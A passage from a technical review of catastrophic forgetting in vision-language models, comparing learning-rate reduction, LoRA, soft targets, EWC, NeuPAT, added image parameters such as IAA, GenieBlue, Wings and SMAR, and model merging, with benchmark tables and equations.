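| Language model with LoRA, $10^{-4}$ | 91.1 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Connector, $10^{-6}$ | 86.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

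(The paper's table gives the third column a different label, but its other results match the one used here.)

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removed nearly all the forgetting and lowered the score on the trained task by only 0.2 points. But the lower rate did not help when the model saw familiar photographs with new questions, such as where an animal lives. Accuracy on these questions fell from 53% to 43%. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with the name of the object in the picture, the tuned model's accuracy fell to under 6%, compared with 42% for the original model. The tuned model had learned to choose the object's name whatever the question. Making half the training examples general image instructions largely fixed this.

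This study tests whether a finished VLM forgets how to answer questions about images. Every test question includes an image and has an option letter as its answer, so the results don't directly measure maths, code or exact formatting in text-only prompts. The failure on new questions, which the low rate didn't prevent, is the closest parallel to a loss of instruction following.

The "low" rate also seems less restrictive given how long the model was trained. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) lists standard rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for LLaVA-1.5-7B and $10^{-5}$ for a newer 4-billion-weight model, which are 10 to 20 times higher than Li and colleagues' $10^{-6}$. But Li and colleagues trained for about 80,000 steps, compared with about 5,200 for LLaVA-1.5. The usual optimisers move a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Ignoring the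 gradual decay of the rate, a weight could therefore move at most about 0.08 in the low-rate run and 0.10 in LLaVA-1.5. These limits are similar, yet the LLaVA-1.5 recipe causes language forgetting in some models.

### Training only some parts of the language model

Another option is to keep the normal learning rate but train only certain weight matrices. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the model lost very little general image ability and still improved by 24.9 points on new tasks.

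Zhu and colleagues did almost as well by training only part of the feed-forward network. In recent models, each neuron has two sets of input weights, called gate and up, which determine how strongly it activates. Its output weights, called down, determine what it adds to the hidden state. Training gate and up while freezing down raised scores on new tasks by 30.5 points and lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2.1. Training all three raised new-task scores by 31.1 points but lowered benchmark scores by 15.7. Freezing the output weights lets the model change when a neuron activates but not what it adds to the hidden state. This limits the shift in output that Zhu and colleagues blame for much of the forgetting.

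The protection was weaker in LLaVA-NeXT. Training only its attention weights lowered the benchmark scores by 7.7 points, training only the gate and up projections lowered them by 8.7, and training the whole language model lowered them by 35.9. None of these benchmarks tests text-only skills.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it:

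$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where the rank $r$ is a small number the developer chooses. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

In Vicuna-7B, the query matrix $W_q$ is 4,096 × 4,096, so it has 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, $A$ and $B$ contain 131,072 numbers each, so LoRA trains 262,144 numbers, 1.6% as many as $W_q$ has. Each layer has four attention matrices of this size and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 × 11,008. LoRA trains 2.5 million numbers per layer instead of 202 million when it is applied to all seven.

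A low rank limits which inputs the change can affect. For an input vector $x$, the matrix $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. If $Ax = 0$, the output stays the same. In the example above, $Ax = 0$ for at least 4,064 of the 4,096 independent input directions.

This restrains drift but doesn't prevent it. Ordinary text rarely stays entirely within the unaffected directions. Training makes $A$ respond to patterns in the training examples, which contain words as well as images, so a text-only prompt can trigger the same change. The rank also doesn't limit the size of $BA$, and a large change in a single direction can do serious damage if text skills depend on that direction.

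LoRA's effect on forgetting varies accordingly. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on images with rank-32 LoRA, its MATH-500 score fell to 46.2, below the 50.4 it scored after vanilla tuning. Srivastava and colleagues tried several LoRA settings on Pythia-160M. The best reduced language forgetting from 7.8 points to 1.7, but two others increased it, to 9.3 and 11.6. The model learned less about images under all of these settings than under vanilla tuning.

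The LoRA ranks were unusually high, at a quarter to half of the full rank. For a square matrix at half rank, $A$ and $B$ together contain as many numbers as $W$, so LoRA restricted the form of the change but not the number of trained values.

### One LoRA run and three in a row

A LoRA run can do great damage even when the one before it looked completely safe. Colasurdo and colleagues showed this with Janus-Pro-7B, which produces both text and images using a shared network with two output heads, one for words and one for pieces of an image. Their runs trained either text prediction or image generation, and none used visual instruction tuning.

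The experiments used material that the base model handled badly, because a run that hardly changes the model can't show whether LoRA protects its other skills. Training on Welsh lowered the perplexity of unseen Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.6, while MMLU accuracy and scores on two tests of image understanding changed by no more than their margins of error. Training on an anime image style raised the perplexity of general English only from 13.7 to 13.8.

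The researchers then did three runs in a row, continuing to train the same LoRA matrices. They tried two orders, both with the anime run in the middle. The table shows perplexity after each run.

| Model | General English | Welsh | Medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.7 | 40.7 | 12.8 |
| **Order A:** after Welsh | 12.2 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| then anime | 229.8 | 4,634 | 140 |
| then medical text | 12.1 | 40.8 | 8.7 |
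| **Order B:** after medical text | 11.9 | 40.8 | 8.7 |
| then anime | 1,950 | 279,441 | 13,513 |
| then Welsh | 12.4 | 9.6 | 10.9 |

After the anime run, perplexity on general English was 17 times the base model's in order A and 142 times in order B. The same run had been harmless when it started from the base model. A final run on text repaired the model's general English, but in order A the model had lost all its Welsh.

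The size of the weight change can't explain the collapse by itself. In order A, the total change was 2.8% of the weights' original size after the anime run, when the model could write only blank space. It rose to 3.3% after the medical run, when general English had recovered. Colasurdo and colleagues did not test whether the collapse depends on reusing the same LoRA matrices. Merging each run's matrices into the model and starting the next run with new ones would test this.

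Lowering the learning rate to a fifth in order A's anime run reduced the damage, but Welsh perplexity still rose to 669. The model also learned almost nothing about the anime style. Its distance from real anime images was 0.26, no better than the base model's 0.24.

What did protect general English was a penalty on the text head. During the anime run, the model also read ordinary text, and training penalised any departure from the base model's probabilities:

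$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Switching off the LoRA matrices gives the base model's probabilities, so the penalty needs no second copy of the model. With the penalty, general English ended at 13.5 instead of 229.8, and the model learned the anime style equally well. Welsh ended at 169, still far worse than in the base model. The base model was already weak in Welsh, so its probabilities couldn't serve as a guide to the language.

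This is promising for language forgetting, because in that case the starting LLM already has the skills the developer wants to keep. However, the researchers tested the penalty in only one order, and the penalty and the perplexity test used text from the same source.

The collapse is less likely in visual instruction tuning because every answer trains the text head, which received no training signal in the anime run without the penalty. The result is more useful as a warning that developers who put a VLM through several stages of LoRA training need to repeat the text tests after each stage.

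### Soft targets and mSGM

Srivastava and colleagues tried to limit changes in the output without a reference model. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Soft targets lower the first to $1-\alpha$ and share $\alpha$ among the rest:

$$y_v = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is the correct token} \\ \alpha/(N-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

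where $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's raw score becomes $p_v - y_v$. As explained earlier, ordinary training keeps pushing down every token that is absent from the answers. With soft targets, the push reverses once a token's probability falls below $\alpha/(N-1)$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about two in ten million. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that keeping some probability on unlikely tokens helps preserve the model's ability to generate text.

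mSGM combines soft targets with LoRA. It is based on SGM, a method for image classifiers that also sets the starting values of new output weights and freezes the old ones. A language model's vocabulary doesn't grow during image training, so Srivastava and colleagues left those two steps out.

They compared the methods on Pythia-160M with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. Both columns use harmonic means.

| Method | Language forgetting | Image score |
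|---|---|---|
| Vanilla tuning | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| LoRA, best setting | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| mSGM | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Soft targets, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Soft targets, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| Soft targets, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 5.0 | 3.5 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, soft targets removed nearly two thirds of the forgetting and doubled the image score. The score doubled mostly because it is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to low values, and vanilla tuning scored below 4% on two tests of reading text in pictures. An ordinary average of the four image tests rises only from 14.7 to 17.8. Values of $\alpha$ ten times higher or lower gave worse image scores than vanilla tuning.

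Soft targets also worked on Pythia-2.8B. Vanilla tuning had lowered the model's Lambada score by 9.2 points, and soft targets recovered about 8 of those points with almost the same image accuracy as vanilla tuning.

The benefit disappeared when Srivastava and colleagues split the LLaVA-1.5 data into four groups and trained Pythia-410M on them one at a time. The table shows language forgetting after training on each group.

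| Method | General instructions | Questions about images | Reading text in images | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla tuning | 0.6 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Soft targets | 0.8 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| LoRA | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| mSGM | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| mSGM with 1% replay | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Training with soft targets alone caused more forgetting than vanilla tuning at every stage, so LoRA probably accounts for most of mSGM's protection here. The method in the last row also replays 1% of the data from earlier groups. The first group includes LLaVA-1.5's text-only conversations, so the replayed data probably contains a little text.

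### Elastic weight consolidation

The methods so far don't measure how much each weight matters for text. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets every weight move but charges more for changing the important ones:

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta_0}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!2}\right]$$

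$\theta_{0,i}$ is the weight's original value, and $F_i$ is its Fisher information, which is high if the weight strongly affects the model's predictions. To estimate $F_i$, a developer runs the original model on text examples $x$, calculates the derivative of each example's log-probability with respect to the weight, and averages the squared derivatives.

For a model that predicts its text well, $F_i$ approximates the curvature of the text loss along that weight. The penalty is therefore a simplified version of the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$ from the discussion of how damage arises. In the earlier example of two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1, EWC would penalize moving the first weight 100 times as heavily as moving the second by the same amount.

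For simplicity, EWC treats the weights as independent. Suppose the text loss depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would do no harm, but EWC would penalise it. Raising both would do twice as much harm as EWC estimates. Tracking every pair would solve this, but a model with 4 billion weights has about 8 billion billion pairs. Even the simple version requires storing two extra numbers per weight, its original value and its Fisher information.

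Jin and colleagues estimated the Fisher information for Qwen3-4B from 2,048 text instructions and chose $\lambda = 10$ from four values. EWC recovered 46% of the average text loss but lowered the image average by 3.5 points compared with vanilla tuning.

### NeuPAT's rules for individual neurons

NeuPAT, whose overall results appear earlier, also tries to identify what text skills depend on, but it works with whole neurons and gives them different rules. It has four steps:

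1. **Measure activity.** The model processes 2,048 text prompts, including code and maths, and 2,048 examples with images. This happens after the alignment stage and doesn't change any weights.
2. **Score each neuron.** For each set of examples, a neuron's importance is

$$s = \|W^{\text{out}}\| \cdot \mathrm{RMS}(h)$$

where $h$ is its activation, RMS is the root mean square over all tokens, and $W^{\text{out}}$ is the vector it writes to the hidden state. The score therefore measures the typical size of the neuron's contribution.

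3. **Select the important neurons.** In each layer, NeuPAT ranks the neurons by text score and takes the smallest group that accounts for 80% of the total. It does the same with the image scores.
4. **Assign roles.** Each neuron's role depends on which of the two groups it belongs to.

Here is a made-up layer with four neurons:

| Neuron | Text score | Image score | In the text group | In the image group | Role | Rule during training |
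|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | Yes | No | Language | Frozen |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | Yes | Yes | Shared | Penalised |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | No | Yes | Image | Free |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | No | No | Reserve | Free |

In Qwen3-4B, about 45% of the neurons are shared, 20% are language neurons, 20% are image neurons and 15% are in reserve. The penalty on the shared neurons is

$$R = \sum_{\text{shared}} \Big[0.1\,\|W^{\text{in}} - W^{\text{in}}_0\|^2 + 0.1\,\big(1 - \cos(W^{\text{out}}, W^{\text{out}}_0)\big)\Big]$$

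The first term discourages changes in when the neuron activates. The second discourages changes in the direction, but not the length, of the vector the neuron writes.

Jin and colleagues tested the rules by changing one at a time. The averages below cover 11 text tests and five image tests. The original LLM averaged 48.99 on the text tests.

| Version | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|
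| Vanilla tuning | 43.92 | 60.98 |
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 |
| Language neurons free | 47.11 | 60.92 |
| Shared neurons free | 47.17 | 60.87 |
| Shared neurons frozen | 49.06 | 60.01 |
| Image neurons frozen | 48.38 | 59.59 |
| Reserve neurons frozen | 48.13 | 60.54 |
| Roles assigned at random | 46.84 | 59.92 |
| Penalty on all neurons | 47.85 | 59.77 |
| All neurons frozen ("Freeze") | 49.48 | 58.61 |

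Freezing the language neurons and penalising the shared ones each add about 1.9 points to the text average. Penalising the shared neurons instead of freezing them adds a point on images without lowering the text average, and leaving the image neurons free to change adds about 1.5.

Assigning roles to neurons at random still recovered 58% of the text performance lost in vanilla tuning. More than half of NeuPAT's text gain therefore seems to come from restricting a large share of the neurons, regardless of which ones. Choosing them by importance accounts for the rest and avoids a loss on images.

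The "Freeze" version did not freeze the whole language model. If it had, its text scores would match the original LLM's, but BBH rose from 47.8 to 53.6 and MATH-500 fell from 64.6 to 61.2. BBH has thousands of questions, so a change that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. NeuPAT's rules apply to feed-forward neurons, so the attention weights probably kept training. If so, most of the text loss in this recipe depends on changes to the feed-forward weights, which fits Zhu and colleagues' results on image benchmarks. However, the 11 tests don't include IFEval, so they don't show whether changes to the attention weights harm instruction following.

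"Freeze" also did best on competition maths, where it recovered 76% of the loss, compared with NeuPAT's 42%. Freezing only the language and shared neurons gave a MATH-500 score of 55.8, even though those neurons account for at least 80% of the text score in every layer. Neurons that contribute little on typical text may still matter for maths. The importance score doesn't capture this, because it measures the size of a neuron's contribution, not its effect on the answer. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so the 5.4-point gap between the two versions is weak evidence at best.

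Smaller differences in the table may be noise. For example, freezing the reserve neurons lowered the text average by 0.9 points, although an extra restriction should not normally increase forgetting, and the DROP benchmark alone accounted for more than half of the decrease. Changing the 80% threshold had a clearer effect. Lowering it to 60% gave averages of 47.8 on text and 61.6 on images, while raising it to 90% gave 49.1 on text and 59.9 on images. A developer can therefore use the threshold to choose how much visual learning to give up for text retention.

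## Giving images their own parameters

Developers can also give a VLM new weights for images, so that visual learning changes the original weights less or not at all. Some of these designs guarantee that text-only output stays the same, while others only encourage separation between visual learning and text skills.

### When text output cannot change

The guarantee holds only if the original weights stay frozen and a prompt without an image passes through those weights alone. Retention is then 100%, as it is when the whole language model stays frozen.

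Two of the four designs in this section meet both conditions. *IAA* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) inserts trainable layers into a frozen model and skips them for text. *GenieBlue* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) swaps some layers in and out on a phone. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal offers the same guarantee. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), its language model stays frozen and only added LoRA modules are trained to handle images and speech.

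CogVLM, an older VLM, shows why both conditions matter. It gives image tokens their own copies of the attention and feed-forward weights, while text tokens use the originals. Lu and colleagues describe the original weights as frozen, but Wang and colleagues report that CogVLM's developers still trained them during instruction tuning, which weakened the model's language abilities. If so, a text-only prompt avoids the image weights but still runs on text weights that instruction tuning has changed.

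The guarantee also stops applying once a conversation contains an image. For a later question about text, the system can either keep using the image path, which may handle text less well, or return to the original model, which can't use the image and has to process the earlier text again. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason not to switch between two models in long mixed conversations.

Their own design, Wings, and SMAR both continue to train the original weights, so neither offers a guarantee.

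| Design | What it adds | Original language model | Path of a text-only prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAA | Extra layers, input embeddings and an output layer | Frozen | Original model only |
| GenieBlue | Copies of a quarter of the layers, LoRA on the rest | Frozen | Original model only |
| Wings | Small attention modules beside every layer, and a router | Trained at a low learning rate | Tuned model and text modules |
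| SMAR | Routing biases and an extra loss | Fully trained | Tuned model, using any expert |

### IAA: extra layers in a frozen model

IAA starts from Llama 3 8B and uses the same image encoder and type of connector as LLaVA-1.5. After each of eight chosen layers, it inserts a trainable layer of the same size:

$$X_{\text{out}} = \phi_{\text{new}}\big(\phi_{\text{frozen}}(X_{\text{in}})\big)$$

Each new layer starts as a copy of the frozen layer before it. Prompts with images also get their own input embeddings and output layer, which are copied from the originals and then trained. At Llama 3's dimensions, the eight new layers hold about 1.7 billion weights, and the embeddings and output layer add about one billion.

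Training starts with the connector alone, then adds the new layers at a much lower learning rate, first on captions and then on instructions.

Wang and colleagues first tried placing the new layers alongside the frozen ones and adding the new layers' output through a gate that started at zero. That version scored 1,425 on MME, a test of visual perception, compared with 1,582 for the final design. Using 14 new layers instead of eight raised the English MMBench score from 72.7 to 74.9. Using 22 raised it further, to 76.0, but the MME score fell below the score with eight layers.

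They compared an eight-layer IAA with LLaVA-Llama3, a VLM with an unfrozen language model, after training on the same 1.2 million examples.

| Text test | LLaVA-Llama3 | IAA | LLaVA-Llama3 ÷ IAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.8 | 68.4 | 82% |
| C-Eval | 40.5 | 51.3 | 79% |
| BBH | 44.6 | 52.8 | 84% |
| HumanEval | 38.4 | 59.2 | 65% |
| Maths | 12.3 | 27.8 | 44% |

IAA processes text with the unchanged Llama 3, so the IAA column gives the starting LLM's scores. The table therefore measures how much language ability LLaVA-Llama3 lost, but does not measure how well IAA learned.

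The extra layers slow down replies about images, raising the average time per MME question by 20%, from 0.103 to 0.124 seconds. A system that handles text, general image questions and locating objects uses about 30 GB of memory. Wang and colleagues estimate 50 GB for three separate models, so a developer who needs only one kind of image model would save less memory.

### GenieBlue: swapping layers on a phone

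Lu and colleagues, a team led by the phone maker vivo, wanted one model for text and images on a phone. They first tried text replay. Full tuning of their BlueLM-3B on seven million examples, of which about 1.5 million were text-only, lowered its average on seven text tests from 60.2 to 43.8. Adding two million more text examples raised the average only to 47.0, recovering 20% of the loss. Scores on MT-Bench and AlignBench, a Chinese test of conversation, did not improve. The team suspects public data contains too few good examples of conversation.

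They also ruled out mixture-of-experts designs, because the processors in current phones could not run them. GenieBlue works as follows:

1. Freeze the language model.
2. Copy a quarter of its layers, spaced evenly through the network.
3. Train the copies fully, along with rank-8 LoRA matrices on the remaining layers, the image encoder and the connector.
4. For a text-only prompt, run the original model. For a prompt with an image, replace the original layers with their trained copies and switch on LoRA.

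The next table shows the results for BlueLM-3B after training on all nine million examples. Lu and colleagues also ran the text tests with the new weights left on.

| Training | Image average | Text average, new weights on | Text average, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 66.2 | 47.0 | |
| LoRA on all layers | 60.8 | 56.3 | 60.2 |
| GenieBlue | 65.5 | 54.4 | 60.2 |

With its new weights on, GenieBlue's text average fell by about 10%. This is probably the best available estimate of how much text ability it loses in a conversation that already contains an image. For Qwen2.5-3B, leaving LoRA on lowered the text average from 60.3 to 49.1, below the 51.5 after full tuning. The protection therefore comes from bypassing the new weights rather than from training only a small number of weights.

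The position of the copied layers affects visual learning. Copying the last quarter of the network gave an average image score of 62.1, and copying the first quarter gave 64.0. Both scores were lower than when the copied layers were evenly spaced.

The final GenieBlue was trained on 645 million examples. It keeps the original language model intact, with a modest loss of efficiency on the phone. It took 0.80 seconds to load, compared with 0.51 for vivo's earlier VLM, BlueLM-V-3B. It used 2.10 GB of memory instead of 1.73 and generated 31 tokens per second instead of 33.

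### Wings: learners beside the attention

Wings is an attempt to correct the attention shift that Zhang and colleagues linked to language forgetting. It adds two small modules, a visual learner and a textual learner, beside the attention part of every layer. Each learner lets the current hidden states $h$ look back at the original input features $x$ of one kind, either image or text:

$$\mathrm{Learner}(h, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h(I+W_Q)\,\big(x(I+W_K)\big)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) x\,(I+W_V)\,W_O$$

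$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and every $W$ is a low-rank product, as in LoRA. $W_O$ starts at zero, so a learner adds nothing until training changes it. A router, which is a single-layer network, reads the main attention weights $a$ and decides how much of each learner's output to add:

$$\mathrm{Attention}_{\text{Wings}} = \mathrm{Attention}_{\text{main}} + r_V(a)\,\mathrm{Learner}_V + r_T(a)\,\mathrm{Learner}_T$$

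The alignment stage trains only the connector and the visual learners. The second stage also trains the textual learners, the router and the language model. A text-only prompt gives the visual learners no image features to attend to, but it still passes through the tuned language model and the textual learners.

Zhang and colleagues built Wings from Qwen1.5-7B and compared it to an ordinary VLM with the same language model, image encoder and training data. The averages below are calculated from their 16 text tests.

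| Test | Qwen1.5-7B | Ordinary VLM | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 | 61.8 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| MMLU | 60.9 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 71.1 | 57.7 | 69.6 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 56.2 | 55.2 | 66.4 |
| MBPP | 37.5 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 51.4 | 52.1 |

Wings recovered 116% of the average loss but only 13% of the loss on GSM8K. The first figure exceeds 100% largely because of a ten-point gain on WSC. None of the 16 tests measures open conversation or exact formatting.

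Lu and colleagues tested a released Wings model on harder tasks and found large losses compared with Qwen1.5-7B. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 22.0 to 14.0, and its MT-Bench grade fell from 5.77 to 4.56. The two sets of results suggest that Wings protects knowledge and reading much better than maths or conversation.

The learners may not account for all of the gains, because the language model was trained at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of LLaVA-1.5's usual rate. That low rate also helps preserve text skills, though Zhang and colleagues found that it weakened answers about images.

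Adding the learners to an existing VLM means repeating the alignment stage. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that Wings still needs some text replay.

### SMAR: steering tokens between experts

SMAR uses the experts that a mixture-of-experts model already has. In Mixtral, a router in each layer scores eight experts for every token, sends the token to the top two and takes a weighted average of their outputs. SMAR adds a trainable bias to each expert's score, with one set of biases for image tokens and another for text tokens. It then controls how much routing differs between the two.

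For token type $m$ (image $v$ or text $t$) and expert $e$, let $F_{m,e}$ be the share of that type's expert selections that go to $e$. Let $R_{m,e}$ be the average weight that tokens of that type give $e$, counting zero when the router does not select it. The routing distribution is

$$\tilde q_{m,e} = \frac{F_{m,e}\,R_{m,e}}{\sum_{e'} F_{m,e'}\,R_{m,e'}}$$

The distance between the image and text distributions is the symmetric KL divergence, which gives the same result in either order:

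$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q_v \,\|\, \tilde q_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\tilde q_t \,\|\, \tilde q_v)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_e p_e \log\frac{p_e}{q_e}$$

SMAR penalises the model only when $d$ leaves a chosen band:

$$L_{\text{SMAR}} = \begin{cases} d_{\min} - d & \text{if } d < d_{\min} \\ d - d_{\max} & \text{if } d > d_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The main experiments use a band from 1.5 to 2.0 and add 0.01 times this penalty to the ordinary training loss.

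A hypothetical layer has two experts, A and B, and sends each token to just one of them. Its routing is weighted towards A for image tokens exactly as strongly as it is towards B for text tokens.

| Image tokens sent to A | Text tokens sent to A | $\tilde q_v$ (A, B) | $\tilde q_t$ (A, B) | $d$ | Penalty before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.19 |
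| 75% | 25% | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 4.29 | 2.29 |

With one expert per token, $F$ and $R$ are equal, so multiplying them squares each share, which is why a 75% preference becomes 0.90. The lower limit pushes the router to separate images from text, and the upper limit leaves some experts to handle both.

SMAR adds almost no overhead when the model runs, but training still updates all the experts and the rest of the language model. A text-only prompt can therefore use weights that image training has changed.

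Most of SMAR's retention gain on Mixtral came from MBPP, and the biases have a similarly uneven effect. With a band from 1.0 to 1.5, adding the biases raised MBPP from 17.4 to 36.4 and MMLU from 63.9 to 67.0, but changed scores on the other three tests by no more than 0.6 points. With the lowest band, 0.1 to 0.5, the router sent most tokens to the same expert from the third layer on.

A smaller experiment on MoE-LLaVA gives more even results. Xia and colleagues retrained its final stage with and without SMAR, and SMAR raised six of seven text scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The MMLU score rose from 52.5 to 53.7, still well below the 58.5 scored by Phi-2, the original LLM.

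### Whether separate experts hold separate skills

SMAR assumes that the experts that mostly handle images will also hold most of what the model learns about images. Experts divide by input type even without a loss term like SMAR's. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) found 462 experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B for which text made up at most 5% of activations.

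But a model may not need the experts it uses most for images. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, disabled groups of experts in the same model and sent their tokens to the next-best ones. They found 727 experts that served almost only image tokens and received a quarter of all image routing. Disabling all 727 lowered accuracy on image tests by less than a point on average. Disabling 424 experts that handled both images and text lowered it by 31.5 points, and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a text-only test, by 22 points.

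This model was not trained with SMAR, and the experiment shows what a finished model relies on, not which weight changes cause forgetting. But it shows that a wide gap between image and text routing is poor evidence that the two skills are stored in separate parameters, so the text retention scores are a better test of SMAR than its routing maps.

### Do protected models see less well?

The main objection to freezing the language model is that it weakens visual learning. *NVLM* (2024) found this loss to be moderate in a design where extra attention layers bring image information into the language model. With its language model frozen, the 72-billion-parameter version performed only about as well as the 34-billion-parameter one, and did worse at reading documents, charts and other text in images.

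The four designs compare well with ordinary training on the same data. (MMMU contains college-level questions about images.)

| Design | Comparison model | Image scores, design against comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IAA | LLaVA-Llama3 | MMMU 39.0 against 36.8; MMBench 69.9 against 68.9 |
| GenieBlue | Full tuning of BlueLM-3B | Average of seven tests 65.5 against 66.2 |
| Wings | Ordinary Qwen1.5 VLM | MMMU 39.9 against 35.1; MMBench 70.5 against 70.9 |
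| SMAR | Unprotected Mixtral VLM | MMBench 72.7 against 72.0; TextVQA 69.2 against 69.6 |

Only IAA and GenieBlue are relevant to the objection to freezing, since Wings and SMAR train the language model. IAA's result is encouraging, but it had billions of extra weights and an additional training stage, so its advantage doesn't show that freezing itself is harmless. GenieBlue is more convincing because full tuning still scored slightly higher, as one would expect. After the much longer final training, GenieBlue averaged 64.2 on eight image tests and BlueLM-V-3B averaged 66.1.

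The amount of trainable capacity inside the network seems to matter most. On DocVQA, a test of reading documents, BlueLM-3B scored 66.2 with LoRA alone, compared with 74.6 after full tuning. GenieBlue's copied layers raised the score to 74.3. Ge and colleagues also found that reading text in images was the only ability that needed the experts' processing of image tokens in all three models they tested. A frozen language model can't adapt how it processes image tokens, which may explain why reading suffers first.

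The newest evidence comes from the opposite extreme, a method that adds no weights inside the language model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-weight connector for GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion weights. The combined model scored 56.8 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, compared with 42.3 without the image. The same method scored 31.9 with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 and 45.3 with a 14-billion-weight one, so a stronger frozen model can make much better use of a small connector.

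The model was much weaker at comparing images. On eight tasks with several images each, providing the images raised its accuracy only from 37.8% to 39.6%. The training data contained only single images, so freezing may not be the cause. When Lee and colleagues trained the connector further on 1,000 examples of matching points between images, accuracy on that task rose from 26% to 56%. They did not train an unfrozen GLM-5.2 for comparison, so it is still unknown how much freezing reduces visual ability at that size.

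## Merging the original weights back after training

A developer who still has the starting LLM can try to repair a finished VLM without further training through model merging, which combines the two models' weights. The designs in the previous section keep two sets of weights and switch between them, but merging produces one language model for all prompts. The two models must have the same architecture, and the developer needs data only to choose how strongly to merge them.

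### The task vector

Let $\theta_0$ be the starting LLM's weights and $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$ the weights of the same network after image training. Their difference is the task vector $\Delta$. A merge adds part of it to the starting weights:

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{VLM}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,P(\Delta)$$

$P$ is a pruning rule that sets some of the changes to zero, and $\alpha$ scales the rest. Without pruning, the result is a weighted average, $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{VLM}}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the VLM's language model and $\alpha = 0$ gives the original.

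Here is a made-up network with four weights:

| Original | After tuning | Change | Changes halved | Two largest changes kept | Random half dropped, rest doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.40 | +0.40 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.05 | −0.525 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Plain scaling, known as task arithmetic, moves every weight part of the way back to its original value. Trimming returns the weights that changed little to their original values and keeps the others at their tuned values. In the last column, the random draw kept the second and fourth changes, so the merged network lacks the largest change.

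*Locate-then-Merge* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) describes the common methods as different pruning rules. TIES trims the smallest weight changes. It also resolves disagreements between task vectors over whether a weight should go up or down, but this step doesn't apply to a single VLM, which has only one task vector. Breadcrumbs removes both the smallest and the largest changes. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest, and DELLA does the same but is more likely to drop small changes.

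The enlargement makes DARE an odd choice for repairing forgetting. If it drops each change with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta'_i] = \Delta_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta'_i - \Delta_i)^2\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\Delta_i^2$$

On average, DARE keeps each weight change at its original size, including the changes that harmed text skills. At full strength, it therefore gives the VLM's own weights plus random noise. With $p = 0.9$, the noise is typically three times as large as the task vector.

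### Putting the whole language model back

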